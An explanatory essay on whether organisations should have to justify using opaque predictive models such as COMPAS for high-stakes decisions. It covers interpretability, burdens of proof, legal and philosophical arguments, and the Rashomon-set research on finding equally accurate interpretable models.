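# Should deployers bear the burden of justifying opacity in high-stakes systems?

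## What does it mean for a model to be opaque, and for someone to carry a burden of proof?

Courts, banks, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models when they decide about people's liberty, credit, health or benefits. Some of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how the inputs lead to the output. Some researchers and lawyers argue that nobody should use an opaque model for such decisions without first showing a good reason for the opacity. A standard example in this debate is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that criminal justice agencies in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to offend again.

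Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed COMPAS in 1998. A case worker enters answers from the person's criminal file and an interview, and the software turns them into scores. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general recidivism score is designed to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. A separate score covers violent offences, and another, for people awaiting trial, covers failure to appear in court and new felony arrests. Each score is a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group of other offenders. If someone scores 4, about 60 percent of the group look riskier and 30 percent less risky. An 8 therefore means that the person ranks high among offenders, not that they have an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

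COMPAS is used at most stages of the criminal justice system. In its summary of the *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), equivant lists modules for pretrial services, jail, probation, prison and parole. Wisconsin Department of Corrections staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the department's *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report*. They use the risk level to place prisoners in programmes, reclassify them, and decide how closely an agent supervises them after release and how to respond if they break the conditions. Judges see the scores in presentence reports, the background files that probation staff prepare before sentencing. Michigan has a *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) for this use, and a defendant in Wisconsin challenged the practice in the state's supreme court.

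### Secrecy and complexity

Northpointe has published part of how its software turns answers into a score. To calculate the violent recidivism score, the software multiplies each of five inputs by a weight and adds the results. The inputs are the person's current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of non-compliance (for example, breaking the terms of an earlier release). Both ages have negative weights, so older people score lower. In its guide, Northpointe writes every weight as the letter "w" and gives no numbers.

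In Northpointe's own worked example, a man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 has several arrests for assault and one for a weapons offence, yet his score is in decile 3, which counts as low. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be in decile 8, which counts as high. Readers can see why the score would rise, but nobody outside the company can see how much each year of age counts, so a defendant cannot recompute the score or argue that age weighs too heavily in it.

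A sum of five terms is easy to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded from the documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if it were not proprietary. This is an inference, because only the designers of COMPAS know its formula, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Some of the five inputs are also scores that the software computes from further answers, so a full disclosure would have to include those calculations. Still, the conclusion looks sound, and the version for defendants awaiting trial supports it. *COMPAS Pretrial Case Manager*, a short profile by the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, lists that version as proprietary, although it has only twelve items and takes ten minutes to complete.

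Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes two kinds of opaque model, or black box: those too complicated for any person to understand and those their owners keep secret. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it is too complicated to understand even if its makers publish them all. The available evidence suggests that COMPAS is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret.

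Secrecy and complexity therefore need different remedies. Disclosure is enough when a model is simple but secret. If equivant published the weights and scoring keys for COMPAS, a defence lawyer could check a score with a calculator. Disclosure does much less for a large neural network. Outsiders would learn which variables it uses and could run tests on it, which is more than they can do with a secret formula, but they would need a simpler model to follow how it produces its outputs. A model that is both secret and complicated needs both remedies, because publishing it would reveal a formula nobody can read, and outsiders still couldn't check a simpler replacement if it were kept secret, as COMPAS is.

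Secrecy can also lead to complexity. As Rudin observes, a rival can easily reconstruct a very simple secret formula from its outputs, so a company that depends on licensing its formula has a reason to make it complicated.

### Degrees of interpretability

An interpretable model is built so that the people concerned can follow how its inputs produce its output. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends partly on who those people are. COMPAS's recidivism scores leave out the seriousness of the current offence, because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict violent reoffending in general. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, and without knowing it they cannot sensibly combine the score with the facts of the crime. Giving judges a plain list of the inputs would solve this problem.

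It would not solve the problem of the defendant, who needs to check the entries one by one. The full assessment draws on more than 130 factors. If staff have a 1 percent chance of mistyping each one, independently of the others, about 73 percent of assessments will contain at least one error. An auditor looking for discrimination instead needs the weights and enough data to see how they affect different groups.

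Interpretability also depends on the kind of data. Rudin and colleagues define it as a set of constraints on a model that differ from one field to the next. Brevity usually makes a model easier to interpret when the data is tabular, meaning arranged in rows and columns, as in credit files or patient records. It doesn't help with photographs, because a model that used only a few pixels would be brief but unclear. A more useful design for images is a network that identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of training images, and shows the user those comparisons.

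Interpretability comes in degrees, even within one kind of data. The clearest models are short rule lists. Rudin gives an example learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The complete model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age, and otherwise predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. A scoring system, in which the user adds up a handful of whole-number points, is only slightly harder to understand.

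A longer model can still be clear to the person it affects. A lender might refuse a loan whenever an applicant meets any one of several hundred conditions. Hardly anyone would read the full list, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied, such as a short credit history together with a past bad debt. Models that are constrained in only one respect are much less interpretable. A developer might require that predicted risk never falls as the number of missed payments rises, but leave the rest of the model as complex as before. Rudin and colleagues call a model fully interpretable when people can understand all of its calculations and partially interpretable when they can understand only some. They prefer fully interpretable models for most problems with tabular data.

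Developers can set the degree themselves. The algorithm behind the Florida rule list searches for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of one more rule. With λ at 0.01, a further rule gets in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A higher λ gives a shorter list. This has a consequence for any law that favours interpretable models: unless the law fixes how much of the model people must be able to follow, and which people, a developer could comply by adding one mild constraint to a model that stays opaque in every other way.

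A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, often by fitting a simpler model to the opaque model's predictions. This account may not match what the opaque model computed, whereas an interpretable model's explanation is its own calculation.

### What a burden of proof does

A burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim. Suppose a landlord wants to keep $300 of a departing tenant's deposit for a carpet stain, and the law puts the burden on the landlord. Lawyers distinguish two duties he then has. The burden of production requires him to bring some evidence that the tenant caused the stain. If he brings none, his claim fails and the tenant need not answer it. The burden of persuasion requires him to have convinced the judge by the end, after the tenant has replied.

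A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how firmly the person with the burden must convince the judge. In most civil disputes in English-speaking countries, that person need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American courts also use a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence", for some grave civil matters such as ending a parent's rights over a child.

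If dated photographs show a clean carpet on the first day and a stain on the last, the landlord wins, whoever carries the burden of proof. If the stain is already there in the first photograph, the tenant wins either way. The burden matters when nobody took photographs and the two stories are equally believable. The judge still has to decide the case, so whoever carries the burden loses. Here the landlord carries it, so the tenant gets the $300 back. If the law had put the burden on the tenant, the landlord would have kept the money on the same evidence.

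A burden of proof decides only doubtful cases, but the standard of proof determines how many cases count as doubtful. A landlord who makes his story 70 percent likely wins if he has to show only that it is more likely than not, but loses if the law demands near certainty. As the evidence gets thinner and the standard gets higher, the question of who carries the burden goes from a minor detail to nearly the whole dispute.

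The public sometimes gets very little evidence about predictive models. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reported that Michigan's corrections department would begin testing a new system for classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026. The classification affects how freely prisoners can move and what training they can get. The department expected predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but did not explain in its announcement how it had calculated the figure. The model could turn out to be opaque, with nobody able to establish whether a simple point score would have predicted violence equally well. The department could then keep the model if the critics carried the burden of proof, but would have to give it up if the department carried the burden.

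### Whose burden, and for which decisions

An organisation that builds a model or system is its developer, which European Union law calls the provider. An organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions is its deployer. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, helped to develop the Michigan system, and the state's corrections department is putting it to use. Similarly, equivant developed COMPAS, and Wisconsin's corrections department deploys it under a paid licence. A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer. When the roles are separate, the developer knows the formula and which alternatives it tried, while the deployer knows the local population and what it wants the prediction for.

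A high-stakes decision is one that seriously affects a person's liberty, health, income or legal position. Advertising falls outside that definition, and Rudin and colleagues doubt that it needs interpretable models. They take the same view of some medical tasks whose results a person can check and correct, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. A decision can be high-stakes even if the model only advises. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases and encourages them to override it, but a score that staff follow the rest of the time still affects what happens to people.

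California's experience suggests that it will be hard to police which systems count as high-stakes, because an agency that classifies its own systems can avoid a rule without breaking it. Under a 2023 law, state agencies must report each year on automated systems that assist or replace human decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. According to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, officials at first reported that they had no such systems, although the state's prisons had by then used COMPAS for years. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) counts six in use, after the department questioned agencies more closely. Six other agencies first reported a high-risk system and then decided that theirs did not meet the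 definition.

Under the justification rule, an organisation may use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision only if someone has first shown a good reason for the opacity. If the evidence is inconclusive, the organisation may not use the model. The rule does not specify who must show what, or to whom. The burden could fall on the developer, the deployer, or partly on each. Whoever bears it might have to prove that no interpretable model predicts as well, or only that they looked for one with reasonable care. A trade secret might or might not count as a good reason. The judge could be a regulator before the model goes into use, a court after someone complains, or the person whose parole or loan is at stake.

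## Who has proposed that opacity must be justified, and on what grounds?

The best-known advocates of a justification rule are Cynthia Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett, both at Duke University. Rudin proposed two versions in a 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper that argued against explaining black boxes. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". The second would let an organisation introduce a black box as long as it reported how accurate interpretable methods are.

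Rudin expected the ban to stop companies from selling recidivism models and possibly credit scores. She also warned that too broad a ban could reduce industry's participation in areas where machine learning might benefit society.

She writes that, under the ban, the onus would fall on organisations to produce black boxes only when no transparent model exists for the task. She does not say who must prove whether one exists, so a seller could argue that its critics have to build a transparent model first.

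### From disclosure to prohibition

Lawmakers could require organisations to disclose, compare or justify, or they could prohibit opaque models outright. A duty to disclose is the weakest of these options. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argued that judges should demand explanations for algorithmic outcomes in the cases before them, and that this would shape the kind of explanation developers offer. Judges could do this without a new statute. But a developer could respond with a post-hoc explanation and keep the opaque model, and nobody would learn whether a clearer one was available.

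A duty to compare black boxes with interpretable models, such as the reporting duty Rudin proposes, would show buyers and critics how much accuracy a black box adds. But the organisation running the comparison usually prefers the black box, and can favour it by building a poor interpretable model. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. She relies on the threat of criticism to keep organisations careful, which works only if outsiders have the data to check the comparison.

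Under a duty to justify, the result of the comparison decides whether the organisation may use the model. In a strict form, a deployer may use an opaque model B only if

(performance of B) − (performance of the best available interpretable model) > m,

where m, the margin, is the largest difference that counts as too small to matter. Rudin's ban in effect sets m at zero, so a black box that is right in 72.1 percent of cases would beat an interpretable model that is right in 72.0 percent. With m at one percentage point, it would lose. Now suppose that the black box scores 74 percent and its rival 72, but on so few test cases that the true gap could be anything from minus 1 to plus 5 points. The deployer has not shown a gap of more than one point. If the deployer carries the burden of proof, it may not use B.

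Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) propose a softer rule in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Interpretable models would be the default for many high-stakes decisions, for example where chance plays a large part in the outcome and where studies of similar problems have found that interpretable models do well. They would allow a black box if it is 100 percent accurate, if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if building an interpretable model is impractical. Hardly any model is right every time, so the exception for perfect accuracy would seldom apply. The exception for impracticality could apply so often that the default has little effect, unless someone other than the deployer decides what is practical.

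A prohibition on opaque systems would apply even if they were more accurate than interpretable ones. Garrett and Rudin (2024) come close to this in *The Right to a Glass Box* when they propose that statutes require interpretable models for most police investigations that could lead to a conviction. They allow exceptions elsewhere in the article, so their overall position is that opacity requires a strong justification.

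### Criminal cases and the constitution

Garrett and Rudin want the government to carry the burden in criminal cases. In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), they called it a "substantial burden". In the 2024 article, they ask for something like a compelling state interest, the standard American courts apply to the most suspect laws, such as those that classify people by race. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, a response to the US National Institute of Justice, urges the same strong presumption.

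Garrett and Rudin describe two situations in which the government might meet this standard. National security could justify keeping parts of a model from the public, although independent researchers would still have to vet it and defence lawyers would need an interpretable version. The government could also use a new system with post-hoc explanations if it predicted much better than any interpretable model. Garrett and Rudin say the burden might be different outside law enforcement, for example when an airport uses face recognition to speed up security checks, though they would worry if the police later used the images.

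They base the presumption on several rights of defendants. Due process requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defence, but they cannot disclose a flaw in a calculation nobody can follow. The Sixth Amendment entitles defendants to confront the witnesses against them, but a lawyer gains little from cross-examining an expert who does not know how the software reached its result. Equal protection forbids deliberate racial discrimination, which an opaque model can hide. Under the federal rule on expert evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case.

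The rule on experts gives the most direct support, because it already puts the burden on whoever relies on the model. However, the federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, which is when judges see COMPAS scores in presentence reports. Garrett and Rudin concede that due process also demands less during investigations, at bail hearings and at sentencing. They argue that the government should still use an interpretable model at these stages because it has so little reason to use a black box. That argument depends on interpretable models predicting equally well. Equal protection claims are difficult for a different reason, because a defendant must prove a discriminatory purpose and not just an unequal result.

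American courts have mostly let prosecutors and judges use black boxes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the defendant's challenge to the use of COMPAS and required only that judges receive written warnings about the tool. Where courts did order disclosure, it sometimes exposed faults. After New Jersey's supreme court made a breathalyser manufacturer reveal its source code, outside analysts found significant errors. After a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its DNA software, experts found serious flaws and the office stopped using it. Both cases are good evidence against secrecy but much weaker evidence against complexity, because the experts could find the faults once they had the code.

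Garrett has since applied the argument to government decisions outside criminal law, such as who is eligible for health benefits. Due process entitles people to meaningful notice and a chance to respond before the state takes their liberty or property, and he says in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) that a black box "offers no notice". One of his examples is Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after face recognition software matched him to surveillance footage. Arteaga won his appeal for information about the software, but he spent nearly four years in pretrial detention fighting for it. Garrett sees the government as choosing between interpretable, well-tested systems and black boxes of uncertain reliability. He leaves out black boxes that do well in thorough tests, which are the hard case for a rule that deployers must justify opacity.

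### Contesting a decision

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know what counted against them and how much. An organisation that uses an opaque model deprives them of this knowledge, so it owes them a reason for using it. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives this argument a philosophical basis in "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. This ability matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid. Washington, D.C., for instance, introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its schoolteachers, and teachers could find nobody to explain why colleagues had lost their jobs.

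Vredenburgh does not conclude that every model must be interpretable, because a right must not impose too great a burden, and a ban on all complex models would do so by ruling out accurate ones that can help to distribute benefits fairly. Vredenburgh thinks it is usually enough for the organisation to state its general rules and the reasons for them, and for people to have free expert help using this information. The Australian government, for example, looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the software had handled their own file.

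Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures where the stakes are high, the decision distributes harms or entitlements, and people cannot learn how to comply with the rules. Criminal punishment and welfare fit this description better than competition for a job.

Where it applies, the argument supports a broader ban than Rudin's. A defendant who cannot follow a score is no better able to contest it when the model is three points more accurate. Anyone who cares only about contestability should therefore want opaque models prohibited even when they are more accurate. A rule that permits them for their accuracy depends on the further claim that better predictions can make up for a weaker defence.

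Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a right to explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar uses of science in policy.

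In a 2026 article, Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation on its own. When decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, requiring explanations that are both true and checkable makes their decisions less accurate. Organisations may still owe explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge had already based a right to explanation on trust in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2021). The conflict with accuracy looks more serious for hiring than for welfare, where a statute fixes most of the criteria in advance.

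Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, seeks a middle way in which people must be able to explain the decision, but not necessarily the model. A caseworker could consult an opaque model as long as she can justify the decision without referring to the model. This would help the person affected only if the caseworker gives her real reasons rather than ones made up to fit the score.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that the usual remedies empower people. Transparency and counterfactual explanations (for example, "you would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt") both leave them dependent on experts. With the free experts Vredenburgh proposes, people could afford that help but would still depend on it. A three-line rule list largely avoids the problem because most people can apply it themselves.

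### Finding errors

Rudin also argues that complicated models make mistakes more likely and harder to find. Her example is COMPAS, which has 130 entries per file. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, about 73 percent of files contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score that people can work out on a short worksheet, has nine factors, so at the same error rate only about 9 percent of its files would contain a mistake.

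This argument supports short models more than interpretable ones. An opaque network with nine inputs would have the same 9 percent chance of at least one wrong entry, and a readable formula with 130 inputs would have the same 73 percent chance. A defendant needs only a copy of the entries to check them, but the formula shows which mistakes matter. A wrong age may change a COMPAS score a great deal, while a wrong answer with almost no weight is not worth a hearing.

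Interpretability helps more when the fault is in the model or its training data. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that picked up the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment and not the patient's body. The researchers noticed, so such faults can be found in a black box, though they are harder to find. In her own work on electrical failures in New York City, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 percent, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. This is a single project reported by an advocate of interpretability, but it illustrates how a readable model can be more accurate than a black box trained once on flawed data.

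### Adding facts that the model leaves out

Judges often have information that a model lacks. Garrett and Rudin reproduce a checklist that New Mexico used to score the risk of new criminal activity, with a maximum of 13 points. Among other items, a defendant gets 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for having had another charge pending at the time of the offence, and 1 for an earlier misdemeanour conviction. A 20-year-old with a pending charge and one such conviction scores 6. The checklist lets a judge do two things that she could not do with a COMPAS decile. She can subtract 3 points if she learns that the pending charge belonged to someone else with the same name, and if she thinks the defendant's youth makes him riskier, she can see that the score already includes it.

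The checklist helps less with facts that are not on it. The judge can see which facts it includes, so she avoids counting them twice. She can also see that it has no entry for the seriousness of the current charge, so she knows to consider that separately, but she has to decide for herself how many points a serious charge should add.

### Profit and the cost of mistakes

Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the commercial appeal of opacity. A company can charge for every use of a secret formula, but can hardly charge for a three-line rule that anyone can copy. A typing error in a complicated score may keep someone in prison for years without affecting the company. Sellers therefore have a reason to prefer opacity and too little reason to be careful. Rudin compares them to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

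In criminal justice, this describes some vendors but not the whole field. Garrett and Rudin report that government agencies develop most risk assessment tools themselves, and that the vast majority are not black boxes. Lawmakers could instead make the vendors pay for errors, but an injured person would first have to show that the score was wrong, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can recompute it.

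Buyers may not insist on explanations either. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of experiments on what people will pay for explanations, reports that some people strategically avoid them because they worry about their image. It concludes that voluntary markets may provide too few explanations, even when these would correct costly errors.

### Trade secrets, gaming and innovation

Sellers object that disclosure would destroy their business. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted this argument in a case about DNA software, reasoning that nobody could market the program if it were available for free. Courts can partly address this objection with a protective order, which lets defence experts see the code but forbids them to pass it on. That may be enough for a trial, but it does not let the public check the program.

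Garrett and Rudin answer that the government should not pay for a secret product if an open one works as well. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum to release an interpretable model to the public, and expects such work to appeal to academics and charitable foundations. Researchers have already released free, open-source software for analysing DNA mixtures. These replies suit governments, which can choose what they buy. A private bank that built a credit model at its own expense has a stronger claim to keep it secret, and the constitutional rights that Garrett and Rudin rely on mainly bind the state.

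Deployers also fear that people will game a formula once they know it. Rudin replies that people can game a system mostly because its designers measured the wrong thing, and that whatever raises a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people have less reason to chase a stand-in for a goal if they learn what brings the goal about. In a university ranking meant to reflect student welfare, for example, recreational facilities are such a stand-in.

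Gaming is hardly a concern with inputs such as age and prior convictions, which people cannot easily fake. It is a greater concern with interview answers, which COMPAS uses. It is also a concern in fraud detection, because fraudsters can learn from a published threshold how much they can take unnoticed. An agency that looks for fraud therefore has a good reason to keep its system secret, but this justifies making the system complex only insofar as outsiders can reconstruct a simple formula more easily.

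The remaining objection is that the rule would prevent useful inventions. Rudin grants that BreezoMeter, a company that predicts air quality, might not have developed its technology if it had been forced to make its models transparent. She does not seem to consider that a great loss. During the 2018 California wildfires, the company's model rated dangerous air as good, while the government's free index would have given a reliable result.

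Other black boxes would be harder to give up. Babic and Cohen (2023) think interpretable models are useful where appropriate, but see real losses of performance in medicine and elsewhere. *From understanding to justifying* makes a similar point about forensics, where expert witnesses increasingly use software to express the strength of evidence as a number. Most forensic fields have no explainable statistical model that can do this, whereas deep learning does it very well in biometrics.

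This conflicts with Garrett and Rudin's claim that black boxes do predictably worse in criminal justice. Both may be right about different kinds of data, since recidivism scores use tables of facts about a person and biometrics often uses images or sound. A prohibition would stop forensic experts from using deep learning even where nothing else works. Under the performance test, they could use it if they showed that the best available interpretable model was worse by more than the margin. Interpretable models already exist for recidivism scoring, so a vendor who appeals to innovation there would have to show that its black box predicts better.

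## Why might an equally accurate interpretable model exist?

A vendor can show that its black box predicts better only if no interpretable model does equally well. Rudin and other researchers have a mathematical reason to expect that an equally accurate interpretable model often exists. On many datasets, a huge number of different models are almost equally accurate, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that people can understand at least one.

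### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" of the data with about the same minimum error (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which several characters give different accounts of the same crime.

Breiman thought that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that Breiman was comparing complex models with simple ones of poor quality. Some were linear formulas, in which risk has to rise or fall steadily with age. Others were decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes/no questions. He built these with CART, a 1984 method that picks one question at a time and never revises its choice, whereas modern methods search for the best tree as a whole. Another option is a generalised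 additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so risk can fall in early adulthood and then level off. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, told Breiman at the time that he had seen no conflict between accuracy and simplicity, but Breiman considered this an exception.

The formal definition starts from a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is

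R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

where θ is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 30 percent of cases and θ is 0.01, R contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 31 percent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to R.

The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio both depend on researchers' choices. Some researchers measure error on the training data and others on fresh data, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that they usually adapt the definition to their purpose. Adding thousands of useless models to the model class F lowers the ratio without making the prediction problem any harder. The tolerance θ works much like the margin in a justification rule.

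### An example with eight groups

Suppose a lender knows whether each applicant has a steady job, savings, and a clean payment record. These three features divide applicants into eight cells, which we assume are equally common. A classifier predicts "repays" or "defaults" for each cell, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible classifiers. The best one predicts repayment if an applicant has at least two of the three features. Let θ be 0.05.

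If there is no noise, everyone in a cell has the same outcome and the best classifier is always right. A classifier that differs from it in even one cell is wrong about at least an eighth of applicants, or 12.5 percent, which is more than θ allows, so only the best classifier qualifies.

Now suppose that only 70 percent of the people in each cell have the majority outcome. The best classifier is wrong 30 percent of the time. Changing its prediction for one cell raises the error there from 30 to 70 percent, which adds 40/8 = 5 points overall. That is just within the tolerance, so the eight classifiers that differ in one cell also qualify, for a total of 9. At 60 percent, each change adds only 20/8 = 2.5 points, so a classifier can differ in up to two cells, and 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 qualify. One of them uses only whether the applicant has a steady job. It differs from the best classifier for applicants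 who have nothing but a job and for those who have everything except a job.

The Rashomon ratio has risen from 0.4 percent to 14 percent, and a one-question rule now counts as almost as good as the best classifier. But the best classifier is right 60 percent of the time, the one-question rule 55 percent, and a coin toss 50 percent. The one-question rule therefore loses half of the best classifier's improvement over guessing, the same fraction as without noise. If the majority share falls to 55 percent, 163 classifiers qualify, including one that approves everybody. A regulator who sets a fixed margin should therefore check how much the best model improves on guessing.

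### From a large set to a simple model

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove that under certain conditions a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. They compare a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. If each model is a point on a map, with models that give similar outputs close together, the good complex models form a region.

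The proof assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that error changes smoothly, so that models with similar outputs have similar errors. If we fit as many non-overlapping circles of radius δ as possible inside the region of good models, each circle contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of its centre. That model is good because the whole circle lies inside the region, and each circle contains a different one because the circles do not overlap. The region therefore contains at least as many good simple models as the number of circles, which is called the packing number.

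The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. If error rises by at most K for each unit of distance, the simple model nearest to the best complex one has an error at most Kδ higher. When Kδ is smaller than θ, that simple model is good enough, however few other good models there are. The size of the set of good models matters only when simple models are too far apart for this to hold.

Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for tables of data. Shallow trees approximate deeper ones, and a boosted model, which adds up many small trees, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be far too large to read, so the equivalence does not by itself provide an interpretable model.

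The simple models have to be well spread among the complex ones; having many of them is not enough. If 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include one. But when Semenova and colleagues estimated this ratio on 38 datasets, using decision trees up to seven questions deep, even the "large" ratios were only about 10^-37 percent. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than 10^39 models to have a fair chance of including a good one.

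The experiments do support the theory in another way. When the ratio was large, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about five percentage points of one another. This suggests an easy test. If several algorithms perform alike, a search for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile. Five points is a wide margin, though, and a regulator might well choose a smaller one. The algorithms also sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small, so a small ratio doesn't prove that no accurate simple model exists.

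### Why noise favours simpler models

Many high-stakes predictions are noisy. Two people leave prison with identical files, one finds work and the other doesn't, and only one is arrested again. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe four steps that lead from such noise to simpler models:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong with probability e, the variance is e(1 − e), which is 0.21 when e is 0.3 and 0.24 when e is 0.4.
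2. The training data then become a worse guide to new cases. With ten training cases from one cell of the lending example, the minority outcome outnumbers the majority outcome about 5 percent of the time at a 70:30 split, but 17 percent of the time at 60:40.
3. An analyst who tests the model on held-out data notices that it has learned accidents of the training data, and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
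4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, because extra complexity creates many more bad models than good ones.

By the packing argument, there may then be even simpler models that do about as well.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Semenova and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of random error in the outcomes. To test the third, they added noise to four real datasets and found that validation led to shallower trees. They prove the fourth for decision trees under certain conditions, and their calculations on 19 datasets are consistent with it. They also randomly flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

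The second step weakens as the data grow. The main term in their bound on the gap between training and true error is proportional to σ/√n, where σ² is the variance and n the number of training cases. With a hundred times as many cases, that term falls to about a tenth. A lender with millions of files may therefore have little need to simplify, even if repayment is hard to predict. Noise also depends on what the organisation records. Job losses may look random if each file has only ten entries, but be partly predictable from bank transactions. The argument is strongest for modest datasets whose inputs leave much of the outcome unexplained.

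### Listing the good models

Researchers can now list every good model in some classes. Rudin and colleagues describe TreeFARMS, which Xin and colleagues published in 2022, as the first algorithm to do so for a nontrivial class. Like the algorithm behind the Florida rule list, it scores each model by adding a penalty for size to the share of training cases the model gets wrong. TreeFARMS works on decision trees, and its penalty is λ for each leaf, an endpoint where the tree makes its prediction. It keeps every tree whose score is within a chosen factor of the lowest.

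Checking every tree individually is infeasible. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that with only 20 yes/no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four. TreeFARMS builds trees one question at a time and works out the lowest value that any completion could reach. If even that value is too high, TreeFARMS discards all the completions together. It also stores its result for each subgroup of cases so that it can reuse the result when different questions lead to the same subgroup.

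In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the tree. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an algorithm that lists the best trees first, so users can stop it at any time. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, saves more work by quickly estimating how well a partial tree could turn out. It can miss good trees when the estimate is too pessimistic, but on datasets where a complete list was available for comparison, it found more than 98 percent of them on average. The table gives some of their timings for trees of up to five questions in a row, with λ at 0.02 and values within 3 percent of the best.

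| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no inputs | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

"Did not finish" means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. So for small trees, the computation required is no longer much of an excuse for not searching for an accurate interpretable model.

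The lists have gaps and duplicates. These algorithms need yes/no inputs, so an analyst has to turn a number such as age into questions like "under 25?". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) found that the list can miss many good trees if the analyst offers too few cut-off points, and it introduces an algorithm that works with ordered numbers directly. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) reports that many of the trees TreeFARMS lists have identical logic and differ only in the order of their questions, so the raw count exaggerates how much choice there is.

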